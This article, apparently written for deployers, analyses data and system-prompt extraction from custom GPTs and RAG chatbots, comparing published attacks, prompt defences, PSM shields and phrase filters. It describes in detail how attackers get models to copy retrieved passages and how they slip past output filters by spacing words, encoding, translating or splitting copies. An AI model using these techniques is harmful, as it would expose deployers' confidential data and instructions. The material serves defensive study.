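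A researcher at Mozilla browsed ChatGPT's sandbox and called users' access to it a design flaw. According to Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Exposes Its Instructions, Knowledge & OS Files*, OpenAI later replied that the access was intended and not a vulnerability. The company pointed to the warning on the upload screen and to its documentation, which included this instruction to builders: "Don't include information you do not want the user to know."

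That advice put the risk on the builder, but the platform's block on direct links suggested that OpenAI meant to keep users from downloading knowledge files. A builder who tested a link with a second account would have seen an error and might have concluded that the files were safe.

OpenAI acknowledged the report from Shen and colleagues, but its 2026 help pages on custom GPTs do not mention a fix for the copying fault. OpenAI still tells builders to enable the code tool if they want a GPT to return downloadable files. Its current guide to creating and editing GPTs covers knowledge files but does not repeat the download warning, although the upload screen may still show it. A builder has no good reason to assume that OpenAI has fixed the fault.

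The larger change is that OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. Those created in Enterprise workspaces retire on 11 December 2026, or on 28 February 2027 if the workspace has an approved deferral or is in the US government's FedRAMP security programme. Dates on other plans may differ. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* explains that builders may be able to move a GPT's instructions and knowledge into a plugin. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, the original GPT then stays usable until its retirement date but becomes read-only, so a builder who wants to remove a file from it or switch off its code tool should do so before migrating.

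### Where to put the data now

A deployer who migrates must also decide whether to put the data in a plugin's skill folders or on their own server. A dataset moved from a knowledge file to a skill folder is still in the package the deployer distributes. OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* notes that workspace administrators can download the skills in their workspace. Some plugins run on the user's computer, where the user may be able to open the files without using the model.

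The 284-out-of-296 result does not apply directly to plugins, which work differently, but the underlying problem is not specific to custom GPTs. If a user can run code in a workspace and that code can read a file, it can usually write the contents to another file or print them in the conversation. Blocking one download link, or even every copy of the original file, leaves many other ways to output the same data. A deployer should therefore treat any file in such a workspace as if the user already has it.

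A server can keep the file out of the workspace, and OpenAI says the developer controls which capabilities the server exposes. OpenAI's *Plugins* requires each tool to return only data directly relevant to the user's request. OpenAI presents this as a privacy rule, but it also suits a company that sells data.

Suppose a pay-survey firm wants its chatbot to chart engineers' median pay in Leeds across six job grades. If the firm uploads its spreadsheet to the code tool's sandbox, the tool needs access to thousands of individual records to plot six points. The firm can instead keep the records on a server, where another tool can calculate the six medians and return only those. The model can still draw the chart, and a user who downloads everything in the sandbox gets only the medians.

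The tool protects the records only if it is narrow. If it accepts any database query, or returns the full table for the model to analyse, the user can again obtain the records. A narrow tool is less flexible, though. One designed only for base salaries can't answer a question about overtime. If customers need to explore the data freely, the firm can put a reduced table in the workspace, containing only figures it is willing to let them keep.

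## How much of a collection can be rebuilt question by question?

If a deployer keeps its file on a server, users can get the data only through the chatbot's answers. In tests on collections of 1,000 documents, automated attackers still reached most of the documents, usually within a few thousand questions. How much of the text they extracted depended on how they asked.

### Asking for the text or asking ordinary questions

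In explicit extraction, the user asks the model to repeat the passages it has retrieved. Qi, Zhang and colleagues did this with 25 custom GPTs. In implicit extraction, the user asks ordinary questions about the subject and collects the answers. A program that asks for the dose of one drug after another is extracting the drug reference implicitly.

Explicit requests for the text can produce its exact wording, but the model may refuse them. Ordinary questions give the model little reason to refuse, but it usually paraphrases in its answers. Paraphrasing is a drawback when copying prose but hardly matters when copying tables.

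The attacker has to write questions that make the search return chunks they don't have yet, and get the model to put the content of those chunks in its answers. Explicit attacks usually do this with messages that each combine a new search text with a fixed instruction to repeat what the search finds.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, measured the two tasks separately. They ran six published attacks, with 200 questions each, on four collections and a range of models that included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Reach was the number of distinct chunks retrieved, as a share of the most that 200 questions could return. Success was the share of questions whose answers reproduced more than half of a retrieved chunk, judged by ROUGE-L recall. The number of distinct chunks leaked, as a share of the same maximum, was roughly the product of the two:

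leakage ≈ reach × success

For example, one attack on a collection of financial texts had a reach of 67.5% and a success rate of 44.0% with GPT-5.1. Multiplying the two gives 29.7%, close to the measured leakage of 30.2%.

Attack success varied widely between models, although reach changed little. The attack from *Pirates of the RAG* (2024), an automated routine that tries to maximise its estimated coverage, leaked 88.3% of the maximum from a collection of company emails when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answers. It leaked 83.2% with GPT-5.1 and 6.8% with DeepSeek-V3. Models that were better at following instructions tended to leak more, so upgrading the model may increase leakage even if nothing else changes.

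### How many questions it should take

A simple calculation gives a baseline for the attacker's first task. Suppose a collection has N chunks and each question returns k of them at random. One question misses a given chunk with probability 1 − k/N, and B independent questions all miss it with probability (1 − k/N)ᴮ. The expected coverage after B questions is therefore

1 − (1 − k/N)ᴮ

If a collection has 1,000 chunks and each search returns 10, an attacker needs at least 70 questions to reach 70% coverage, and only if no chunk comes back twice. With random retrieval, the number of questions B satisfies 0.99ᴮ = 0.3, so the attacker needs about 120. The extra 50 questions make up for repeats. By the time the attacker has 70% of the chunks, an average of seven in every ten results are chunks they already have.

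### How RAGCrawler chooses its questions

In *Connect the Dots*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested implicit extraction under these conditions. They sampled 1,000 documents from each of four collections: TREC-COVID (coronavirus research), SciDocs (scientific papers), NFCorpus (medical and nutrition texts) and Healthcare (patients' questions with the replies). They set the search to return 10 documents. The attacker knew the general topic and saw only the chatbot's answers.

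An ideal attacker would always ask the question expected to return the most new chunks. A real attacker can't see which chunks the search returned, so the team's attack, RAGCrawler, estimates its progress from the answers.

1. A language model picks out the things and relationships mentioned in each answer and adds them to a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. An answer about Tarbexol might link the drug to its dose and its kidney cut-off.
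2. RAGCrawler scores each item in the graph by how much new information earlier questions about it produced. Items it has rarely asked about get a bonus, much as rarely used strategies did in *Just Ask*. So do items with an obvious gap. If most drugs in the graph have a recheck interval and Tarbexol has none, RAGCrawler has a good reason to ask about it.
3. A language model turns the chosen item into a natural-sounding question. If the question is too similar to an earlier one, RAGCrawler discards it and picks another item.

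With 1,000 questions, RAGCrawler reached an average of 66.8% of the documents across the four collections and four answering models. Yao and colleagues gave two earlier attacks the same number of questions. IKEA, the implicit attack in *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), reached 46.1%. It moves from keyword to keyword, and in these tests it often stayed in areas it had already covered. RAGThief, an explicit attack, reached 9.6%. It uses a language model to continue passages already obtained and searches for more with the continuations, but it can drift away from what the collection contains.

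RAGThief extracted nothing when GPT-4o mini wrote the answers. With the same model, RAGCrawler reached between 46.5% and 79.9% of each collection, because its questions contained nothing that would trigger a refusal.

Yao and colleagues also extended a RAGCrawler run to 5,000 questions, using Llama 3.1 8B to generate the answers. The last row of the table gives the results of the formula for random retrieval.

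| Collection | Questions for 50% | Questions for 70% | Questions for 90% | Coverage after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 1,107 | 4,040 | not reached | 72.5% |
| SciDocs | 457 | 1,163 | 3,330 | 93.6% |
| NFCorpus | 200 | 595 | 1,753 | 97.7% |
| Healthcare | 209 | 568 | 2,434 | 94.1% |
| Random retrieval | 69 | 120 | 230 | almost 100% |

RAGCrawler needed 568 to 4,040 questions for 70% coverage, about five to 34 times as many as random retrieval would take, mainly because real search results overlap. Two questions about kidney doses return many of the same entries, and an entry that is never among the ten best matches stays hidden however many questions the attacker asks. On Healthcare, 568 questions could return 5,680 results, of which about one in eight was new, compared with about one in 58 on TREC-COVID. Some of the shortfall comes from questions the model declined to answer,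 which Yao and colleagues counted as returning nothing.

Later documents take more questions to find. On TREC-COVID, RAGCrawler needed about two questions for each of the first 500 documents. Going from 60% to 70% of the collection took another 2,068 questions, or more than 20 for each new document.

Coverage differed between the four collections even though they were the same size, so a deployer can't work out its exposure from the number of chunks alone. Coverage also depends on the embedding model. When Yao and colleagues replaced it, coverage of TREC-COVID after 1,000 questions rose from 49.4% to 76.5%, but Healthcare's fell from 80.7% to 72.8%.

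### What the mathematical guarantee covers

Yao and colleagues prove that if the ideal attacker always asks the question with the highest expected gain, its expected coverage is at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best possible strategy could achieve with the same number of questions.

The proof depends on diminishing returns. The more chunks an attacker already has, the fewer new ones a given question can add. Suppose the best strategy reaches C chunks with B questions. Whatever the attacker has found so far, those B questions would together close the remaining gap to C, so at least one of them must close at least 1/B of it on average. An attacker who picks the best question each time therefore reduces the gap to at most C(1 − 1/B)ᴮ after B questions, which is less than C/e.

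This guarantee applies to an idealised attacker who knows the expected gain of every possible question. RAGCrawler estimates the gain from its graph and evaluates only a small set of questions, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The proof also assumes that the system answers each question independently, which may be false for a chatbot that uses earlier messages in the conversation.

The 63% guarantee is a share of what the best attacker could reach, so its closeness to RAGCrawler's average coverage of 66.8% is a coincidence. If the best attacker could reach only half of a collection, the guaranteed coverage would be about 32% of the collection.

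### What the attacker ends up with

Coverage counts the documents retrieved, but an answer may contain only a single fact from each. To measure how much of the content got through, Yao and colleagues calculated semantic fidelity by taking each document's highest cosine similarity to any answer the attacker had collected, then averaging over the collection. RAGCrawler averaged 0.605, IKEA 0.559 and RAGThief 0.417. These scores are not shares of the content. In one test on NFCorpus, RAGThief reached only 6.1% of the documents and still scored 0.451, presumably because medical texts resemble one another. RAGCrawler reached 79.7% there but scored only 0.698.

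A more practical test is whether the stolen answers can support a rival product. Yao and colleagues built substitute chatbots that searched the collected answers instead of the original documents, and put about 2,000 test questions to each. The substitutes built with RAGCrawler answered 38.1% of the questions on SciDocs, 38.4% on TREC-COVID and 52.6% on NFCorpus, and declined the rest. The researchers checked only how closely the answers resembled the original service's, so some may have been wrong. The average semantic similarity was between 0.59 and 0.70.

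Few customers would switch to a service that can't answer half of their questions. A rival could still use the partial copy to fill gaps in its own data, and a company could easily ask more than 1,000 questions.

The substitute built from IKEA's answers on SciDocs did far worse. It answered only 1.8% of the questions, although IKEA had reached 51.3% of the documents. Yao and colleagues attribute this to IKEA concentrating on a limited part of the collection, but that can't be the whole explanation, since IKEA reached about half of the documents. IKEA's answers probably also lacked the details needed to answer the test questions.

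Wang and colleagues report much better results for IKEA, which starts with keywords for the topic and avoids those that resemble earlier failures. After a useful answer, it looks for a new keyword close to the answer but as far as possible from the question that produced it. The researchers tested it on collections that included medical conversations, Harry Potter, Pokémon and legal contracts, with Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3 among the answering models. They report that it extracted over 91% of text chunks with a 96% success rate, and that a substitute service came close to the original on multiple-choice and open questions.

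The 91% probably describes efficiency (the share of returned chunks that were new), since extraction efficiency is the study's main score and its largest source dataset has 5.33 million rows. It shouldn't be compared directly with the 46.1% coverage in the RAGCrawler tests. The comparison in *LeakDojo* was less favourable to IKEA. With Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1, IKEA extracted between 7.0% and 30.2% of the maximum for 200 questions, although that benchmark gives no credit for a loose paraphrase.

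An attacker who gathers ordinary answers also has to work out which parts came from the collection. If the chatbot answers a question about Tarbexol with a dose and two sentences of general advice about kidneys, the advice may come from the model's training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry*, separate the two by putting the same question to a model without the collection. Their classifier, trained on the differences between the answers, identified the sentences drawn from the collection with over 90% accuracy when the collection covered one subject, and with 80% when it covered several. Mixing in general knowledge therefore makes the copied data harder to clean up without hiding it.

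### When the attacker asks for the wording

Explicit attacks recover far more of the original text if the model complies with the instruction to repeat it. SECRET, the attack in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, uses a language model to reword that instruction until the target complies. To find new chunks, it alternates between two kinds of query: random passages from public text, which may reach a new part of the collection, and altered versions of documents it has already extracted, which tend to retrieve their neighbours.

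The researchers tested the SECRET attack in 2025 on a collection of 1,000 medical conversations, with each question retrieving 10 of them. They counted a conversation as extracted only if the copy could be turned into the original with no more than about one character edit in ten. Retrieving the whole collection would take at least 100 questions. After that many, SECRET had extracted 25.5% to 30.4% of it, depending on the model. After 300 questions, it had extracted 36.5% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 48–49% from Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. The best earlier attack in the comparison extracted 11.1% from Claude.

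Random retrieval would have reached 63% of the collection after 100 questions and 95% after 300. SECRET got the models to reproduce passages in nearly every answer, so it fell short mainly because the searches returned the same passages again.

*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, November 2026) presents an explicit attack that needs no language model of its own. The attack takes a passage it has already extracted and swaps words until the passage's vector has moved away from those of earlier searches. It then sends the altered passage to the chatbot with an instruction to repeat whatever the search returns. The altered text can be nonsense because it only has to steer the search.

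Coşğun and colleagues tested SNAPRAG and RAGCrawler on the same systems, using five collections of 1,000 passages. They counted a chunk as recovered if its ROUGE-L score with the extracted text was above 0.5. This standard is looser than SECRET's, and the reworded Tarbexol sentence that scored 0.77 earlier would meet it. The table shows the results after 1,000 questions.

| Collection | RAGCrawler: coverage | RAGCrawler: recovered | SNAPRAG: coverage | SNAPRAG: recovered |
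|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 49.0% | 0.1% | 50.6% | 50.2% |
| Wikipedia | 63.9% | 1.0% | 51.5% | 50.6% |
| Neural Bridge (mixed subjects) | 38.4% | 0.4% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| TREC-COVID | 73.4% | 0.2% | 92.6% | 92.1% |
| SciDocs | 84.1% | 0.5% | 97.3% | 96.9% |

SNAPRAG recovered the text of nearly every chunk it reached. RAGCrawler reached a similar share of some collections but recovered almost none of the wording. A publisher whose collection is valuable for its wording would therefore have lost most of its text to SNAPRAG but little to RAGCrawler.

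Facts are a different matter. RAGCrawler's answers may contain many of the facts in the documents it reached, but neither team counted them.

SNAPRAG needed between 208 and 997 questions to recover half of a collection. It was fastest on TREC-COVID and SciDocs, where the search returned 10 chunks at a time instead of three or five. The next-best attack needed 1.18 to 1.98 times as many questions.

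How attacks compare depends heavily on who runs them. Yao and colleagues measured RAGThief's coverage at 13.1% on TREC-COVID and 5.3% on SciDocs, while Coşğun and colleagues measured 86.2% and 78.7%. Both studies used the same answering model, the same family of embedding models, 10 results per question and the same number of documents and questions. But they used different implementations of RAGThief, which may account for much of the gap. A low score for one attack therefore isn't good evidence that explicit extraction fails.

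SNAPRAG's targets were all small open-weight models with at most 8 billion parameters, and SECRET's were products from 2024 and early 2025, so these results don't show how often a current model such as GPT-6 Astra would repeat retrieved passages when asked. *LeakDojo* tested GPT-5.1, a capable commercial model closer to current products, and found that without extra defences it could still leak most of what the search returned.

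### Whether size and cost protect a collection

The collections in these tests were much smaller than many commercial ones. Yao and colleagues drew their TREC-COVID sample from 171,300 documents. They checked that each sample had about the same spread of subjects as the full collection, but that check doesn't test how well a search works when many more similar documents could fill the same ten places.

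Yao and colleagues also ran a larger test on NFCorpus and Healthcare, with 2,000 documents and 5,000 questions. They published the results as coverage curves without exact numbers, and left out TREC-COVID, the hardest collection to cover. They argue that RAGCrawler can scale to millions of documents because the work of processing each answer doesn't depend on the size of the collection. That is true for each question, but a larger collection also takes more questions.

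Covering 70% of the full TREC-COVID collection would take at least 12,000 questions at 10 results each, or about 20,600 if retrieval were random. At RAGCrawler's rate of 4,040 questions per 1,000 documents, it would take about 690,000. This projection is rough, but it suggests that an attacker who starts with only the topic would find it hard to copy most of a very large and repetitive collection unnoticed.

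Money is a weaker obstacle. Yao and colleagues cite a price of $20 per 1,000 requests for a commercial search service. At that rate, the questions needed for 70% of their samples would cost between $11 and $81. Running RAGCrawler's own language model added $0.33 to $0.53 for 1,000 questions. Even the 690,000 questions would cost only about $14,000, but Wang and colleagues cite building costs of $5.1 million for DBpedia and $120 million for Cyc, two large knowledge bases. A limit on questions per account would therefore slow an attacker more than the price of each question would.

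For some products, the attacker's job is much easier than in any of these experiments. RAGCrawler and SNAPRAG spend most of their effort finding out what a collection contains. A rival of the drug-reference publisher already knows, because the names of medicines are public. If the search finds the right entry every time, the rival can cover the whole reference by asking one question for each of 3,000 names, without a knowledge graph or altered passages. The same applies to pay data organised by job and city, or to any other collection whose index a competitor can write down in advance.

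## Do instructions to paraphrase or stay silent hold?

The easiest defence against these attacks is for the deployer to add a few sentences to the prompt. A secrecy instruction tells the model not to reveal its source text, and a summary instruction tells it to answer in its own words and include no more than the question needs. In tests on models from 2024, summary instructions often cut copying sharply, but neither kind of instruction stops a user from collecting facts.

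### Why a summary instruction is easier to follow

Suppose a pharmacist asks for the exact wording of the Tarbexol entry so she can quote it in a patient's notes. A rival copying the drug reference could send the same message. A secrecy instruction leaves the model to judge who is asking, but the model can't tell from the message, so it may refuse a paying customer or give the entry to a competitor.

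Whether a model refuses depends heavily on how the request is worded. In their benchmark of attacks on RAG systems, Qi and colleagues compared four ways of telling a model to repeat the passages it had retrieved. Requests that began by telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions worked least often, because they tended to trigger its safety training. Detailed, multi-step copying instructions asked for the same text and worked most often.

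A model instructed to summarize doesn't have to judge intent. It can give everyone a short paraphrase, which is all that most honest users want. The pharmacist can no longer get an exact quotation, but the publisher could give her a link to the entry on its website.

An instruction to summarize the passages can fail when a user asks the model to copy them, because both requests are in the context and the model may follow the user's.

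### How the two instructions performed

Qi and colleagues presented their benchmark at KDD 2026, a data-mining conference. They ran six attacks against four defences on four collections: medical conversations, company emails from Enron, Harry Potter text and Pokémon entries.

In five of the six attacks, the attacker explicitly asks for the retrieved text. Three of these use random search texts of different kinds. DGEA aims each search as far as possible from the passages already extracted, and CopyBreak alternates between searching for new subjects and for text that probably comes just before or after an extracted passage. In the sixth attack, IKEA, the attacker asks ordinary questions.

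Two of the four defences are a secrecy instruction and a summary instruction. The other two, a check on incoming questions and a similarity threshold for the search, act before the model writes anything.

The secrecy instruction, in the system prompt, told the model not to reveal raw or private information from the retrieved passages. The summary instruction, an idea credited in the benchmark to Zeng and colleagues (2024), came before the question and passages in the user's message and asked for a summary containing just enough to answer the question. When an attack used random search text, the retrieved passages were often unrelated to it, so the model had nothing relevant to summarise and could return an empty answer.

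The summary and secrecy instructions both made answers less similar to the retrieved passages in the five attacks that asked for copies. In a separate comparison on the Harry Potter and Pokémon collections, the summary instruction did better. Averaged over all the attacks, semantic similarity between answers and passages was 60.8 out of 100 with the summary instruction and 82.1 with the secrecy instruction. The secrecy instruction did worse even though it was in the system prompt, which should have given it priority. The comparison doesn't include a score with no defence, so it doesn't show how much either instruction reduced similarity.

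The clearest figures for copied wording come from two extra collections, one of Vietnamese medical questions and answers and one of Chinese doctor-patient conversations. The table gives the average ROUGE-L score between answers and retrieved passages. A score of 100 means the model reproduced every retrieved passage exactly.

| Attack | Vietnamese: no defence | Vietnamese: summary instruction | Chinese: no defence | Chinese: summary instruction |
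|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 100.00 | 4.17 | 60.71 | 36.08 |
| DGEA | 98.99 | 12.88 | 53.35 | 20.81 |
| IKEA | 1.98 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

On the Vietnamese collection, the summary instruction cut the score by 96% for the random-token attack and by 87% for DGEA. On the Chinese collection, it cut the scores by 41% and 61%, respectively. Qi and colleagues don't explain the difference. Part of it may come from the measure, since ROUGE-L depends on how software divides a text into words, and written Chinese has no spaces between them. But a score of 36.08 means substantial overlap, so a deployer can't assume the Vietnamese result will hold for its own data.

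The drop from 100.00 to 4.17 also matters less than it seems to, because the random-token attack was mostly copying the same few passages. Only 7.5% of the passages it retrieved from the Vietnamese collection were distinct. DGEA is the more serious threat, since about 40% of the passages it retrieved were distinct. The summary instruction did not reduce the share of distinct passages for either attack, because it only affects what the model writes after the search.

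The benchmark covered GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Newer models may follow a summary instruction more reliably, but they may also be better at following a user's instruction to copy. Qi and colleagues did not measure whether the summary instruction made answers to honest questions less useful, which a deployer would need to know before adopting the instruction.

### Why ordinary questions get past both instructions

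In the benchmark, the secrecy instruction reduced success rates for most attacks, but IKEA's stayed comparatively high because its ordinary questions give the model little reason to refuse.

The summary instruction is to paraphrase, which the model mostly does anyway with such questions, so IKEA's scores for copied wording were close to zero even with no defence.

The benchmark's scoring method also makes IKEA look less harmful. The researchers match each part of the other attacks' answers with one retrieved passage, but they compare IKEA's whole answer with all the retrieved passages joined together. A short answer therefore gets a low score even if the model copied every word of it. Suppose a search returns 1,000 words that include the 19-word Tarbexol entry, and the model prints the entry exactly. The user now has the complete entry, but the ROUGE-L score is only 2 × 19 / (1,000 + 19),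 or about 3.7%, which is higher than any of IKEA's scores in the table.

The summary instruction reduced IKEA's Vietnamese score from 1.98 to 0.11, possibly because the answers became shorter. If so, each question may also have revealed fewer facts, but the benchmark doesn't count them. IKEA's searches still reached almost as much new material as before. Distinct passages made up 24.2% of its results without the instruction and 23.5% with it.

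### What a paraphrase can't protect

A price, a dose or a salary is the same fact however the model words it. Take an invented row from the pay-survey firm's table:

| Job | City | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, grade 3 | Leeds | £41,200 | £46,700 | £53,900 |

A customer asks what a typical grade 3 engineer earns in Leeds. The model follows its summary instruction and replies that half of them earn less than £46,700. The reply shares almost no wording with the table, but it gives the customer the exact median, which they can type into a spreadsheet.

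The second part of the summary instruction, to include no more than the question needs, does help a little. The model left out the two quartiles, so the customer got one figure instead of three. If the table has 2,000 rows and the model gives only one figure per answer, copying the whole table takes 6,000 questions instead of 2,000. But the customer could reasonably ask for the median and both quartiles in one question, and the instruction would then allow the model to give all three.

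The firm could tell the model to round salaries to the nearest thousand pounds. The customer would then get £47,000, which reveals less of the original data. But some customers pay for more precise figures, and a drug publisher can't round its doses at all.

### Rewriting the collection in advance

Telling a chatbot to summarize leaves the original wording in its context, where a persistent user may still get the chatbot to repeat it. A deployer can avoid this by having a language model rewrite the whole collection beforehand and letting the chatbot search only the rewritten version. Even if the chatbot then copies everything it retrieves, it can't print the original sentences unless the rewriting left some of them unchanged.

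Qi and colleagues tested a method of this kind called SAGE. On the Harry Potter and Pokémon collections, it reduced the average semantic similarity between the answers and the source passages to 53.1, compared with 60.8 for the summary instruction. They also tested VAGUE-GATE, which paraphrases only the sensitive parts of retrieved passages just before they reach the model. It was less effective, with an average similarity of 75.5, because it left most of the surrounding text unchanged.

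Rewriting the Pokémon collection of about 1,300 entries cost $1.60 and took around two hours. The researchers estimated that rewriting the 517,000 Enron emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days, which they consider a serious obstacle for large collections. But $6,100 would be a minor expense for many commercial collections, and rewriting a reference with 3,000 short entries would probably cost only a few dollars. Checking the result would cost far more, since the publisher would need someone to confirm that the rewriting had not changed a dose or dropped a warning.

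Rewriting protects the publisher's prose but not its product. A rival who copies every rewritten entry gets a complete drug reference in different words.

### Searching for a better secrecy instruction

An instruction to summarize does little to protect the system prompt itself, because a competitor can use a good summary of its rules. The deployer has to rely on an instruction to keep the prompt secret, and its wording matters. In *Just Ask*, a secrecy instruction that described the attacks cut the similarity score by 18.4%, while a plain one cut it by 6.0%.

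Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, automated the search for better wording. Their method, Prompt Sensitivity Minimization, leaves the deployer's system prompt unchanged and appends a short protective text, which they call a shield. They put it at the end because models tend to give more weight to the end of a long context and to the most recent of two conflicting instructions.

1. A language model writes five candidate shields.
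2. The software adds each shield to the system prompt and sends the model 50 extraction requests. It also asks ordinary questions to check that the product still works.
3. It gives each shield a score that combines leakage with any loss of usefulness.
4. The language model sees the ten best shields so far with their scores, and writes five new ones. The process runs for up to ten rounds.

For each extraction request a, the software calculates rₐ, the ROUGE-L recall, or share of the system prompt that the reply reproduces. It then combines the 50 results into one leakage score:

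L = (1/10) · ln Σₐ exp(10 · rₐ)

This score depends mostly on the most successful requests, so a shield can't do well by stopping 49 of them and letting the last one through. Usefulness U measures how close the protected model's answers are to a set of reference answers, relative to the unprotected model. The search looks for the shield with the lowest value of

L + 100 · max(0, 0.9 − U)

The second term is zero while U is at least 0.9, and quickly becomes very large below that.

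A perfect shield doesn't get a leakage score of zero. If none of the 50 requests recovers anything, L is (ln 50)/10, or about 0.39. Jawad and Brunel give U of at least 0.9 and L below 0.65 as an example stopping condition for the search. Under that condition, one request could still recover about 64% of the system prompt if the other 49 recovered nothing.

The researchers tested the finished shields with extraction requests that they had not used in the search. The table gives the results for 30 system prompts written for typical applications and a set of 59 requests. The percentages show how often a separate language model judged that a reply contained at least a paraphrase of the system prompt.

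| Model | No defence | Plain secrecy instruction | PSM shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 42% | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59% | 51% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 11% | 4% |

The shields clearly did better than the plain instruction. They also did better than a decoy, which is a false instruction placed before the real prompt to mislead attackers. The decoy increased leakage on GPT-4o mini from 27% to 32%.

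These percentages are averages over single requests, but an attacker can send all 59. At an 8% success rate, about five would succeed against the average system prompt on GPT-5 mini, although the successes may be concentrated on a few poorly protected prompts. The tests also left out attacks that build up over a conversation.

The shields did not make the models noticeably less useful by the study's measure. Average usefulness ranged from 99.7% to 114.8% of the unprotected model's score. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, so a score above 100% means only that the protected model's answers were closer to GPT-4o's than the unprotected model's were.

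Finding a shield can take 2,500 extraction attempts for each system prompt, plus the ordinary questions. After that, the shield is a short piece of text that adds almost nothing to the cost of running the product. PSM is worth trying for a deployer that mainly needs to protect its instructions. It offers much less to a deployer that mainly needs to protect data, because Jawad and Brunel tested only whether models could hide their instructions, not whether a shield can stop a model from copying passages that it needs for its answers.

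### What OpenAI wants its models to do

Secrecy instructions work better if the developer has trained the model to respect them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version), the company's public description of how its models should behave, tells them to protect system prompts and any private content that a deployer supplies in messages, files or connected services. If the deployer hasn't marked what the model may share, the model should use its judgement and lean towards treating the material as confidential.

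OpenAI compares the model to a customer-service agent who has studied a training manual. The agent can use the manual to answer questions but shouldn't hand it over, describe how it is organised or reveal that it exists, unless company policy allows this. The model may therefore refuse to repeat confidential material, and should avoid paraphrasing it in a way that would let someone reconstruct it.

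OpenAI's rules are stricter about lying. Normally the model should neither confirm nor deny that confidential instructions exist. In one example, a hidden instruction bans a certain word and the user asks whether the instructions mention it. Both "yes" and "no" violate the rules, so the model should decline to answer. It may lie only as a last resort, when this is strictly necessary to protect something explicitly marked as confidential or when the user is clearly trying in bad faith to trick it into revealing higher-level instructions.

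The drug-reference publisher has little reason to hide that the collection exists, since its customers pay to use it. OpenAI encourages deployers to mark which parts of their instructions the model may share, and the publisher could do the same for its data. It could let the model name the reference and give any fact a user asks about, but not print whole entries or list the contents.

The rule against paraphrases that allow reconstruction is hard to apply to a data product. Every dose the model gives helps someone rebuild the dose table, and the *Model Spec* doesn't define how many doses are too many. The model also can't reliably judge this from one conversation, because it may not have access to earlier ones in which the same customer asked about 2,000 other drugs.

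The *Model Spec* describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they don't always behave that way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document is usually up to three months ahead of the models, and that training can fail to produce the intended behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

OpenAI also changes the rules often. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list four updates between September 2025 and August 2026, the first of which clarified the wording on confidential messages. A larger revision on 29 October 2026 reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, and changed some default behaviours, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The announcement doesn't mention confidentiality, so a deployer relying on the 2025 rules should check them against the current text.

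## Can filters on questions and answers stop copying?

An instruction protects data only if the model follows it, whereas a filter is separate software that runs even if the model ignores its instructions. An input filter checks each question before the system searches the collection. An output filter checks each answer and can block or redact it before the user sees it. In tests, output filters stopped almost all long word-for-word copies, but users still got many of the facts.

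### How a phrase filter works

The simplest output filters look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. With n set to eight words, such a filter works like this:

1. Before launch, the software normalises the protected text. It changes every letter to lower case, removes the punctuation and reduces all spacing to single spaces.
2. It stores every run of eight words in an index. A text of m words has m − 7 of these runs, so the 19-word Tarbexol entry has 12.
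3. When the model writes an answer, the software normalises it in the same way and looks up each of its eight-word runs in the index.
4. It redacts any run it finds there and sends the rest of the answer to the user.

If the model writes "Halve the dose when clearance falls below 30, then check again in a fortnight," the filter removes the first eight words because they match a run of words in the index.

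Now suppose the model writes "Halve the dose when clearance drops below 30 and recheck after two weeks." This copies 12 of the 13 words in the entry's second sentence and has a ROUGE-L score of 0.92. But the one changed word splits the copy into runs of five and seven words, so the filter lets it through.

A filter that looked for shorter runs would catch the second answer, but it would also flag more harmless text. Even a filter that looks for eight-word runs could flag a stock phrase such as "talk to your doctor or pharmacist before taking". The deployer can remove such phrases from the index.

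Redaction can also make an answer dangerous. In the first example, the pharmacist would learn when to check again but not that she should halve the dose. A drug publisher would do better to withhold the whole answer and have the model write a new one.

### Spaced-out, encoded and translated copies

Normalisation matters because a user can ask the model to put a slash or another separator between the words, and a filter that compares the raw text then finds no match. In tests by Liu and colleagues, this trick let 95.7% of the answers that had copied 20 tokens with no filter get past a raw-text filter on Qwen3-8B, and 100% on Phi-4-14B. A filter that compared normalised text stopped all of them.

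Encoded text is harder to filter. In Base64, "Tarbexol" becomes "VGFyYmV4b2w=", which contains no word to look up. The filter has to recognise the encoding and decode it before comparing, and it can only do this for encodings its designers anticipated. It would miss a newly invented code, such as the punctuation counts that Fairoze and colleagues used to extract a Social Security number. The settings-file requests that worked well for Sahu and colleagues are easier to filter, because the original wording is still there.

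A user can also spread the copy over several replies. When the attacker in Liu and colleagues' study asked for a document in four parts, the normalised filter missed 2.6% of the copies on Qwen3-8B and 7.7% on Phi-4-14B. Checking all the replies in a session together caught the copies it missed.

Translation changes nearly every word, so a filter for English phrases has almost nothing to match. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, got commercial chatbots to output their system prompts in other languages, then translated the results back into English. They also tested a filter based on five-word runs, which failed more often with more capable models because those models are better at changing the form of their output on request.

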